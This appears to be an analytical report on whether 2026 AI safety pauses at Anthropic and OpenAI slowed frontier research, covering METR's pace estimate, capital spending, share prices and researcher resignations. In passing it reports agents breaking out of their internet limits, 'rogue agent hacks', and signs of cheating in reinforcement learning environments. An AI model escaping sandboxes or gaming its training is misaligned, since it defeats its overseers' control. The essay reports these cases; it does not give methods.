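In early April, Anthropic began a security drive that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The transfers began nearly four months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, although they look like a response because Axios reported them alongside the summer's training pause. Moving researchers out of pretraining is the change most likely to have slowed frontier research, but Anthropic did not say how many moved.

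After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused the higher-risk environments for its unreleased models for several weeks while it built a detector for attempts to escape them. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed human review and others needed a better detector. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models, a broader pause than Anthropic described.

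Twelve days before this disclosure, Anthropic had said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its own pause was probably already under way, so anyone relying on its public statements that week would have missed it.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, the longest delay with a stated length. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" given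 how small the lead between American companies usually is. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of risk aversion among the pauses because the company gave up time to prevent a possible problem, while OpenAI was repairing an existing one.

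Anthropic also restricted its own staff. Amodei wrote, in a passage that Johnson quotes, that it had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, which is a smaller version of the same restriction. If a new model makes researchers 20% faster, they lose 2.8 days of work at their old pace by waiting two weeks, and they make that up in a little over two days once they have the model. A developer that finished three such models in four months would lose about a week. With the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require, it would lose four to six times as much time on each model.

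| When (2026) | What the developer stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded part of one reinforcement learning run | 3 days of training | Signs of cheating |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its environments | About a month | Faults appearing faster than staff could check |
| Summer | OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | The Hugging Face incident; Astra's possible Critical ability |
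| Summer | OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given | The same |
| August | Anthropic halted its higher-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some | The incidents disclosed in July |
| From late September | OpenAI suspended work with tools on its most capable models | No length given | An agent that got past its internet limits |
| November to January | Anthropic postponed pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Precaution |
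| From November | Anthropic barred each new frontier model from research on later ones | 14 days per model | Precaution |

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Anthropic's models improved faster than before during the months that contained most of its pauses. This is the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators, whose combined time equalled about two and a half full-time staff, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use.

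They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. News reports often shortened this to "twice as fast as a year ago". Infobae's Spanish-language article *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

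The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 with other reasonable choices of method, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because the company tunes its models to such tests less than its rivals do. For the frontier as a whole, 1.4 may be the better guide.

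METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also noted that progress could quicken further as AI takes over more research tasks.

Much of the evidence of faster progress comes from models that the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that someone who looked only at released models could still see a single jump, at Mythos, followed by the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Anthropic finished training three of them, in July, August to September, and September to October. It had clearly not stopped frontier research, though without the pauses the models might have been better or finished earlier.

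METR's data run to October 2026, so its estimate that Anthropic's pace doubled already includes any slowdown from the April freeze, the staff transfers and the August pause. The pace might have been even higher without them. The estimate does not cover the pretraining delay, which began after METR had finished.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to people. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If METR is right about the cause, restrictions on internal use deserve more attention than their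 length suggests, because they take away the tool that speeds up the work most.

Anthropic said it redacted so much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said full disclosure risked "handing out a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The redactions weaken METR's explanation more than its headline figure, because METR could publish its overall conclusions freely.

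### What a six-week stop would cost

Suppose Anthropic keeps up the doubled pace for another year but stops all research for six weeks. It would lose 11.5% of the year's work but still make about 1.77 times (2 × 46/52) the yearly progress of the earlier period.

A six-week stop cancels the gain from the speed-up only if the pace of research has risen by less than about 13%. At 1.3 times the earlier pace, the stop still leaves 1.15 times the earlier progress. At 1.1 times, the lowest of METR's alternative results, it leaves 0.97 times, slightly less than before the speed-up.

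The figure of 1.77 overstates the loss, because Anthropic delayed the start of one pretraining run rather than stopping all research. Its researchers could still run small experiments, apply more reinforcement learning to existing models, and use the wait to improve the delayed run. If a third of the year's progress depended on starting that run on time, the loss would be a third as large, and the year would produce about 1.92 times the earlier progress.

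But delays can also compound, because each new model helps to build the next. Suppose the pace of research rises steadily and doubles over the year. If a standstill postpones that rise too, the year loses its last and fastest six weeks, which is about 15% of its progress instead of 11.5%. The difference is modest for a single delay, but it would grow if the pace rose more steeply, as people who expect recursive self-improvement predict.

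The two effects work in opposite directions, and no public data show how large either one is. The first seems larger here, since Anthropic's researchers could still use their existing models throughout the pretraining delay. By the same calculation, OpenAI's two-week halt could have removed at most 4% of a year's work, not counting the longer hold on its largest run.

### How much the different stages of training matter

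AI also took on more of the research during the year of pauses. Tech Trenches reports that, by an Anthropic index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The index doesn't measure how fast the next model improves. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI has said it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028, but this is a plan rather than a measurement.

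In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied publicly available models for METR and found that the abilities most useful in AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

None of these figures separates pretraining from reinforcement learning, which matters because the two companies paused different stages. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that none should cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve but arguing that loss does not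 reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

In his examples, reported by the Chinese outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and its o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

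These numbers suggest that a pretraining delay slows progress less than its length implies, at least at first. OpenAI gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss, so Anthropic could keep improving its models until January by giving them more reinforcement learning. It had recent models to work with. Kaplan's charts show unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model has a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells, according to 凤凰网. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's pauses in reinforcement learning may have slowed progress more per week than Anthropic's pretraining delay, and a loss curve would not show them.

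The effect of the pretraining delay will also take time to appear. A model whose training slipped from November to January would not have reached researchers for some months even on the original schedule, so the delay could not affect any measurement from 2026.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations (arithmetic steps in the whole training run), and many of them with far fewer. That is consistent with METR's finding that more computing power did not cause the speed-up. If better methods matter more than bigger runs, pausing the largest run, as OpenAI did, slows research less than it seems to, as long as smaller experiments continue.

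Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a faulty environment can teach a model to cheat. He favored combining several measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside evaluators, and a waiting period before a model helps to build its successor. Anthropic had by then postponed its own pretraining, so it was relying partly on the kind of restriction he had warned about.

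### Whether outsiders can verify a pause

Almost everything known about the pauses comes from the companies that made them. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic could see the dates of its pretraining run, and objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for the run to begin. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November while the training run, which no customer could see, was delayed. Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait, and that Amodei named nobody to check the wait or publish a log of it.

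Anthropic had accepted the principle behind this objection months earlier. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that in June the company floated a global mechanism for slowing AI development and said laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the company meant it, and said of Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead."

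The best reply is that Anthropic first disclosed the pretraining delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches concedes. Anthropic also filed before the planned start in November, so it was not simply renaming a deadline it had already missed, although it may have foreseen missing it.

But a true statement to investors can still mislead them. If the chips or data for the run would have arrived late anyway, Anthropic could truthfully say it had chosen to wait, even though it lost little by waiting.

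Outside evaluators could settle some of this. By late November, Anthropic had embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Johnson. They could compare the planned date of a training run with the actual one, and METR has already published the months in which Anthropic finished three unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposed that the company report how it divides its computing power and let outside evaluators monitor the figures. During a real pause in training, those figures should show chips moving to other work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

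OpenAI announced its pauses in blog posts, which carry less legal weight than a prospectus. Its September account is still believable, because a company inventing a pause to look responsible would hardly have added that its staff were confused about whether to stop the run and that the run continued for hours after the alarm.

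## Whether investors and companies spend less

A training pause lasts weeks, but companies commit money to chips and data centres years in advance. If fear of AI leaves research short of money, as Jensen Huang claimed, the shortage should appear in company accounts and in the terms on which developers raise capital.

### Spending from 2023 to 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the largest builders of data centres. Their combined capital spending, the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, rose from $155 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2024 (Platformonomics, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2025) and $416.4 billion in 2025 (Platformonomics, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). As of October 2026, their latest plans for the year totalled between $720 billion and $740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

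| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $155 billion | – |
| 2024 | $251 billion | 62% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 66% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720 to $740 billion | 73% to 78% |

Most of this money goes on data centres, though Amazon also spends heavily on other things. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, added Oracle to the four companies and fitted a curve to their spending from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2025. It estimated growth of 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. That single rate fits the whole period well, even though the period includes Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the public alarm that followed. Planned spending for 2026, the year of the break-ins and training pauses, implies growth at or slightly above that rate.

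Investment in private AI companies grew faster still. It rose 127.5% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), and reached $344.7 billion, according to AI to ROI's *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Together, these figures imply about $152 billion in 2024. In the first three months of 2026, AI startups raised roughly $242 billion, about 80% of venture capital worldwide, according to Crunchbase figures relayed by Digital Applied (2026). The annual and quarterly figures count somewhat different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

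Nvidia's revenue rose from $130.5 billion in fiscal 2025 to $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%*. By September 2026, the company was forecasting $108 billion for a single quarter, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Asked the AI Industry to Slow Down* (2026).

### Slower growth in computing power

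Growth has slowed in one measure, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The slowdown began just after the first wave of public alarm, so the timing is consistent with fear as a cause.

Epoch AI's explanations concern the chip market, not fear. The 2023 figure was exceptional because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its newest generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Supply was also a limit in 2025, when manufacturers could not package chips or make the fast memory that goes with them quickly enough, as Epoch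 AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026.

The four companies' spending in dollars grew faster each year while growth in computing power fell. If frightened buyers had caused the slowdown, they should have spent less as well.

Industry-wide totals are also a poor guide to frontier research, because the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic's probably grew faster. By these estimates, the two companies that talk most about danger were expanding faster than the industry.

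### Why rising totals do not rule out an effect

While chips are scarce, fear could reduce demand without reducing sales. Suppose factories can make 100 units of computing power in a year and buyers want 130. If fear cut demand to 115, the factories would still sell 100. If it cut demand to 90, sales would fall by 10, even though demand had fallen by 40. A small amount of fear would therefore not change total sales or slow research, though it might change which company got the chips.

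Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", as quoted by Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

A shortage of cash may soon matter more than a shortage of chips. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the five largest spenders was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing by only 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in that quarter, according to Fitzgerald. A company that pays for data centres out of its own profits can ignore nervous investors for a long time. Once it has to borrow or sell shares, investors' fears can directly affect its budget, whether they fear a catastrophe or a poor return. Any slowdown after 2026 will also have an obvious explanation unrelated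 to safety, which is a lack of cash.

Forecasts from before and after an alarming event show more clearly than annual totals whether spending fell in response. Wall Street's forecast of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). During those months Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its ability to find security flaws. The four companies' own combined plans also barely changed, from $720–745 billion in July, before Amodei and Altman called for slower development, to $720–740 billion at the end of October. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late with capacity, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount.

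This is fairly strong evidence that the calls for pacing did not reduce spending in 2026. It is weaker evidence about later years, since companies had ordered most of their 2026 equipment long before. But Amazon, Google and others told investors in October to expect substantially more spending in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars that year, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

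### Share prices after the September essay

Share prices respond to news within minutes, but companies take months to change their spending plans. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk supported it over the weekend. When American markets opened on Monday, the main index of chip companies fell almost 6%, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that Nvidia ended the day down about 3% and that SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11%.

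Financial economists use an event study to estimate how much of such a fall an announcement caused. They estimate how a share normally moves with the wider market, then subtract that expected movement from the actual one. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, was down 1.7% in early trading that Monday, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*. If chip shares usually move twice as far as that index, about 3.4 points of their 6% fall would be normal for such a day, leaving about 2.6 points to explain.

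Factors other than the essay could also explain the rest of the decline. On the same day, oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and traders increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Nvidia had already lost about 5% in the week before Amodei published.

The differences between companies are more informative than the general fall. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, though Meta had been down earlier in the day. High oil prices and interest rates are unlikely to have helped these companies while hurting chipmakers. A slower AI race might have done both, as the analyst Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson explained to Roytburg. Nvidia depends on its customers' spending, but if AI progress slowed, Google and Microsoft could stop building data centres and keep earning income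 from the ones they had.

So some investors probably did think that caution might reduce spending on AI, but few seem to have thought it likely. Luria himself doubted that the developers were slowing down, since none had announced a pause in training, and an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told the *Los Angeles Times* that he expected no material slowdown. Three weeks later, on 6 October, AI shares drove the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to a record.

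SoftBank's shares may have fallen for another reason. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" and citing safety. SoftBank's shareholders had therefore lost the prospect of an early sale, whatever they believed about the pace of research. Altman's decision is the clearest case of a developer giving up a chance to raise money over safety, although turbulent markets would have been a good commercial reason to wait.

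Because OpenAI decided not to list its shares, there is also no share price to show directly how investors reacted when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The stock market set its record eight days later, so the cancellation didn't frighten investors away from AI companies in general.

### The sell-off of November

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, after a year of warnings, incidents and pauses. On Friday 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and finished more than 10% below its October record, according to WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Shares in chip companies fell 10.7% on average, and Nvidia's fell 13.8%. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1% on its second day as a public company.

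Analysts mostly blamed the sell-off on fears that share prices had risen too far, that companies were spending more than AI would earn back, and that higher interest rates would make borrowing more expensive, according to WFTV's *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving*. Nvidia's shares had lost more than a quarter of their value since its chief executive, Huang, left suddenly after a scandal that month. Analysts named his departure as a major cause of the sell-off. They did not mention the doomers, who Huang had warned would scare investors away.

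Of the items on the analysts' lists, the mid-term elections came closest to a fear of AI. Newly elected Democrats promised to crack down on the industry, and the incoming governors of Texas and Georgia had vowed to stop new data-centre construction. This was a political risk for investors, and it could slow research if states carried out the threats. But the backlash was against data centres, which opponents commonly criticise for the electricity, water and land they use.

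Investors had the same financial worries a year earlier. In November 2025, Michigan Public's *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* described their unease about debt, returns, and deals in which Nvidia financed its own customers. Morgan Stanley then expected large technology companies to spend about $3 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2028 and to cover only half of it with their own cash. The incidents of 2026 can't have created worries that came before them. The share price falls at the end of October 2026 are also consistent with financial worries. Alphabet lost almost 13% in a day and Amazon about 7% after disappointing results and heavy spending, while Microsoft, whose results were better, rose.

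Analysts' same-day explanations for a market fall are partly guesses, and investors afraid of AI might say they were concerned about valuations. Still, if safety had been a major reason for the fall, Anthropic, which had just published 93 pages of risks, should have been among the worst performers, but it fell less than Nvidia or the average chipmaker.

### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Anthropic's shares were already public when it announced that it had postponed pretraining, so the market's response looks like a good test of how investors view caution. The shares closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, according to WPXI, though the rise was about 7% in some accounts of the day. This could be read as a sign that investors reward caution.

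But index funds had to buy the shares that day, because the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic at the close. MSCI had announced this about ten days earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. The shares were also already recovering. They touched $73.85 on 25 November and had regained about 24% by the last close before the announcement, according to the price history in the German article *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). They rose another 8.3% on 3 December, when Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its own leading index.

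Index purchases do not always lift a share. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). So nobody can credit the whole rise to the index.

The size of the rise is a further reason to doubt that the delay caused much of it. The 15.9% gain added more than $200 billion to the company's value. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's total sales over six weeks would be less than $8 billion, so the cost and the direct benefit of a six-week delay would both be far smaller than the gain. Investors could have taken the announcement as a sign of something larger, such as a lower chance of disaster or of a government crackdown, but the price alone isn't enough to separate that effect from those of the index buying and the recovery. The safest conclusion is that the delay did not cause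 a large fall.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share sale is a better test of whether warnings deter investors, because the company had to describe the dangers in a legal document before anyone could buy. An early draft of its prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September, gave about 80 pages to risks and 48 to the business, according to Wang and Soni. Although investors read that the technology could threaten humanity, they paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 Anthropic had expected. The company raised about $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, plus $26 billion in a private sale at the same time.

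The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell below $83 within a week during the sell-off, and then recovered. Some investors may have paid less than they would have for an equally profitable company with safer products, and market prices can't rule that out. But a developer that can raise $107 billion in a few days after such warnings has not lost access to capital.

In its prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. It said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI, but that the returns on its safety investment were unclear, and it gave no figure for what it spends. It also warned that new models drive customer use, and therefore revenue, so delaying a model reduces sales.

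Anthropic's growth allows a rough upper limit on that cost. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the quarter before, according to thezvi. If all of that growth came from new models and the company's entire schedule slipped by six weeks, sales at any later date would be about 16% lower, the level they would otherwise have reached six weeks earlier. On a quarter the size of the third, that is about $2.6 billion. The real loss should be much smaller, because only one pretraining run was late and the company could keep improving and selling its other models.

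Anthropic could easily afford to lose $2.6 billion. At the end of June, before the share sale, it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the loss would be 2% of its holdings. Its long-term commitments are much larger, about $800 billion for computing power by thezvi's count, so a delay of years could be dangerous, though a delay of weeks is not.

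In September, Anthropic disclosed how it had divided its research computing power during one week of July. Safety work received about 6%, according to Wang and Soni. Moving that share to other research would have given that research about 6.4% more computing power. This is a rough upper limit on how much using computing power for safety slows capabilities research, and some safety work also makes models more useful. That week may not be typical, and the company later moved more staff to safety.

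But by Thezvi's reading, Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that its central plan is to have AI build its successors, and that rivals will beat it if it fails. He also concluded that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company would limit its pace only if the whole industry did. In November it postponed a training run and adopted its 14-day wait without an industry-wide agreement, so the prospectus understated how much it would do alone. But investors had bought shares in a company that promised faster research, and they now have a reason to object if caution threatens that research.

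Insurance is another way risk aversion can affect funding. According to CBS News, Anthropic wrote that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company that can't buy insurance has to bear the loss itself, and so do its shareholders, though this evidently did not stop them from buying shares.

### Managers who expect regulation

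Customers' fears can also affect developers. In an experiment reported in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen, Michael Webb and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar surveyed more than a thousand managers at American companies. They showed randomly chosen managers information about different kinds of AI regulation, such as a general law on algorithms or rules on data privacy, and then asked about their plans. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' answers should come from the information.

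Managers who read about regulation considered safety, privacy, bias and transparency more important, and were less inclined to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on developing an AI strategy and less on training their employees to use AI and buying AI software.

The experiment shows that news of legal risk alone can make buyers more hesitant, which supports one step in the argument that alarm slows AI. But the managers were stating intentions they did not have to act on, and they did so years before ChatGPT. They were customers for AI in general, and none of their budgets paid for frontier research directly. Their reaction also suggests that fear partly redirects a company's AI budget instead of shrinking it. Demand for AI then grew so fast that developers' revenue soared despite any such hesitation.

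### Money for developers that promise safety

Caution may also change which developers get money. The extreme case is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in June 2024. The company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not rush the work. With no revenue, it raised $1 billion within three months and about $2 billion more in 2025 at a reported valuation of about $32 billion.

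Investors in Sutskever's company accepted years without sales, which is roughly what Huang argues frightened investors would refuse to do. But they may have invested because of Sutskever rather than the company's caution. He had helped make some of the field's most important discoveries, and might have raised as much for a company that never mentioned safety.

Anthropic is a larger example. The company tries to attract business customers by emphasising safety, and Boston 25 News suggests that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways its main selling point. On the day Amodei's essay helped lower Nvidia's share price, reports appeared that Nvidia was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time, had dismissed warnings like Amodei's as nonsense.

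Such investments support frontier research more than safety research. If the July sample is typical, about $6 of every $100 that Anthropic spends on computing power for research goes to safety work. An investor who chooses Anthropic over a less cautious developer may change how carefully someone builds the next frontier model, but still pays for that model.

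## Whether researchers avoid the field or the employer

Few people know how to train a frontier model, so worry about AI could slow research by keeping them away, even at companies with plenty of money and chips. A worried person can stay out of the field, leave it, or choose an employer that seems more careful. Staying out or leaving shrinks the workforce. Changing employers only moves the work, although it may reward careful companies and give careless ones a reason to improve.

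### Students and new doctorates

The supply of AI specialists has grown since the public alarm about AI in 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 442 people with new AI doctorates from American and Canadian universities took jobs in companies, universities or government in 2024, up 22% from 362 in 2022. Universities hired most of the extra graduates, taking on 145, up from 79. Companies hired 288, up from 280, so their share fell from 77% to 65%.

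Fear might have contributed to that fall, since companies do almost all frontier research. But the data do not include graduates' reasons, and companies hired slightly more graduates than before. Most of the 2024 graduates began their doctorates before ChatGPT existed, so their numbers can't show whether later warnings discouraged anyone from starting one.

Undergraduate enrolment in computer science at four-year American universities fell 11% between 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI links this to a weaker job market for new programmers, as AI takes over some routine coding. But the number of master's graduates in subjects related to AI software rose 17% between 2023 and 2024.

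Young people who change course because of AI mostly worry about their job prospects. *College students are in search of 'AI-proof' majors* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a 2025 Harvard poll in which about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. One student in Ohio switched from business analytics to marketing because AI can now do the basic coding and statistics she was learning. In a British survey described in *AI early career fears rise* (FE News), 13% of students and recent graduates had changed their career plans because of AI, up from 10% a year earlier. Of those, 69% said the fear that AI could replace them influenced the decision. *My message to young people is simple* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that fears about AI's effect on careers are keeping young people out of science and technology.

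Jensen Huang was partly right in May 2026 when he worried about graduates abandoning software engineering. But these students are reacting to the prospect that AI will replace them, not refusing to build something dangerous. The effect on frontier research will also be slow, because a student who chose another subject in 2025 would not graduate until about 2029.

Students have moral objections to some employers but seldom act on them. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. On average, respondents ranked pay as the most important of six listed considerations and ethical concerns as the least important. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The researchers pointed out when respondents had applied to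 a company whose conduct conflicted with a concern they had stated. Only 55% of these respondents then said they were less likely to apply.

The survey covered military work, exploitative working conditions, the environment, privacy and mental health, but not catastrophic risks from AI. The sample is also small, so it is only indirect evidence on AI laboratories. Its most useful finding is that students thought few others shared their concerns. About 30% were concerned about military use of their work, but they guessed that only 17% of people in their field were. On privacy, 22% felt strong concern and guessed that 1% of the field did. People who think hardly anyone else objects have little reason to expect that refusing a job will achieve anything. Students often said that if they turned a job down, the company would hire someone else.

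### The people who left

Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects in images. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. Other researchers published the next version of YOLO that April.

Geoffrey Hinton is the most famous person to have left a company over AI's dangers, but he was 75 when he left Google in 2023 and also said it was time to retire. His departure publicised the danger more than it reduced the workforce.

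Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is a better test, because he was 27 and working on frontier models. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI, where he was a core contributor to GPT-4o. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for putting safety first. A week before resigning, he switched from training models to safety research. He left two months before his shares vested and said the money had barely affected his decision.

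Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. He thought people at OpenAI often hadn't grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He wanted American laboratories to agree on a slower pace, and thought a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary. He didn't expect his resignation to slow the race, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

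Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests how well its safety methods hold up, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger wrote as a current employee, and Hindustan Times described him as one the next day, though press coverage of the two men together could suggest that he had left too. He said Anthropic was trying its best and that the risk from its present models was low. The Free Press Journal also reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown intervened.

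Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that both companies had safety-related resignations before Coxon's. Some of those people stayed in the field. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024 complaining that safety had become less important than products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, went on to lead Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed in Polish by RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, Coxon was one of the first people to leave Anthropic over AI risk. Several others had left OpenAI and other companies for that reason in recent years.

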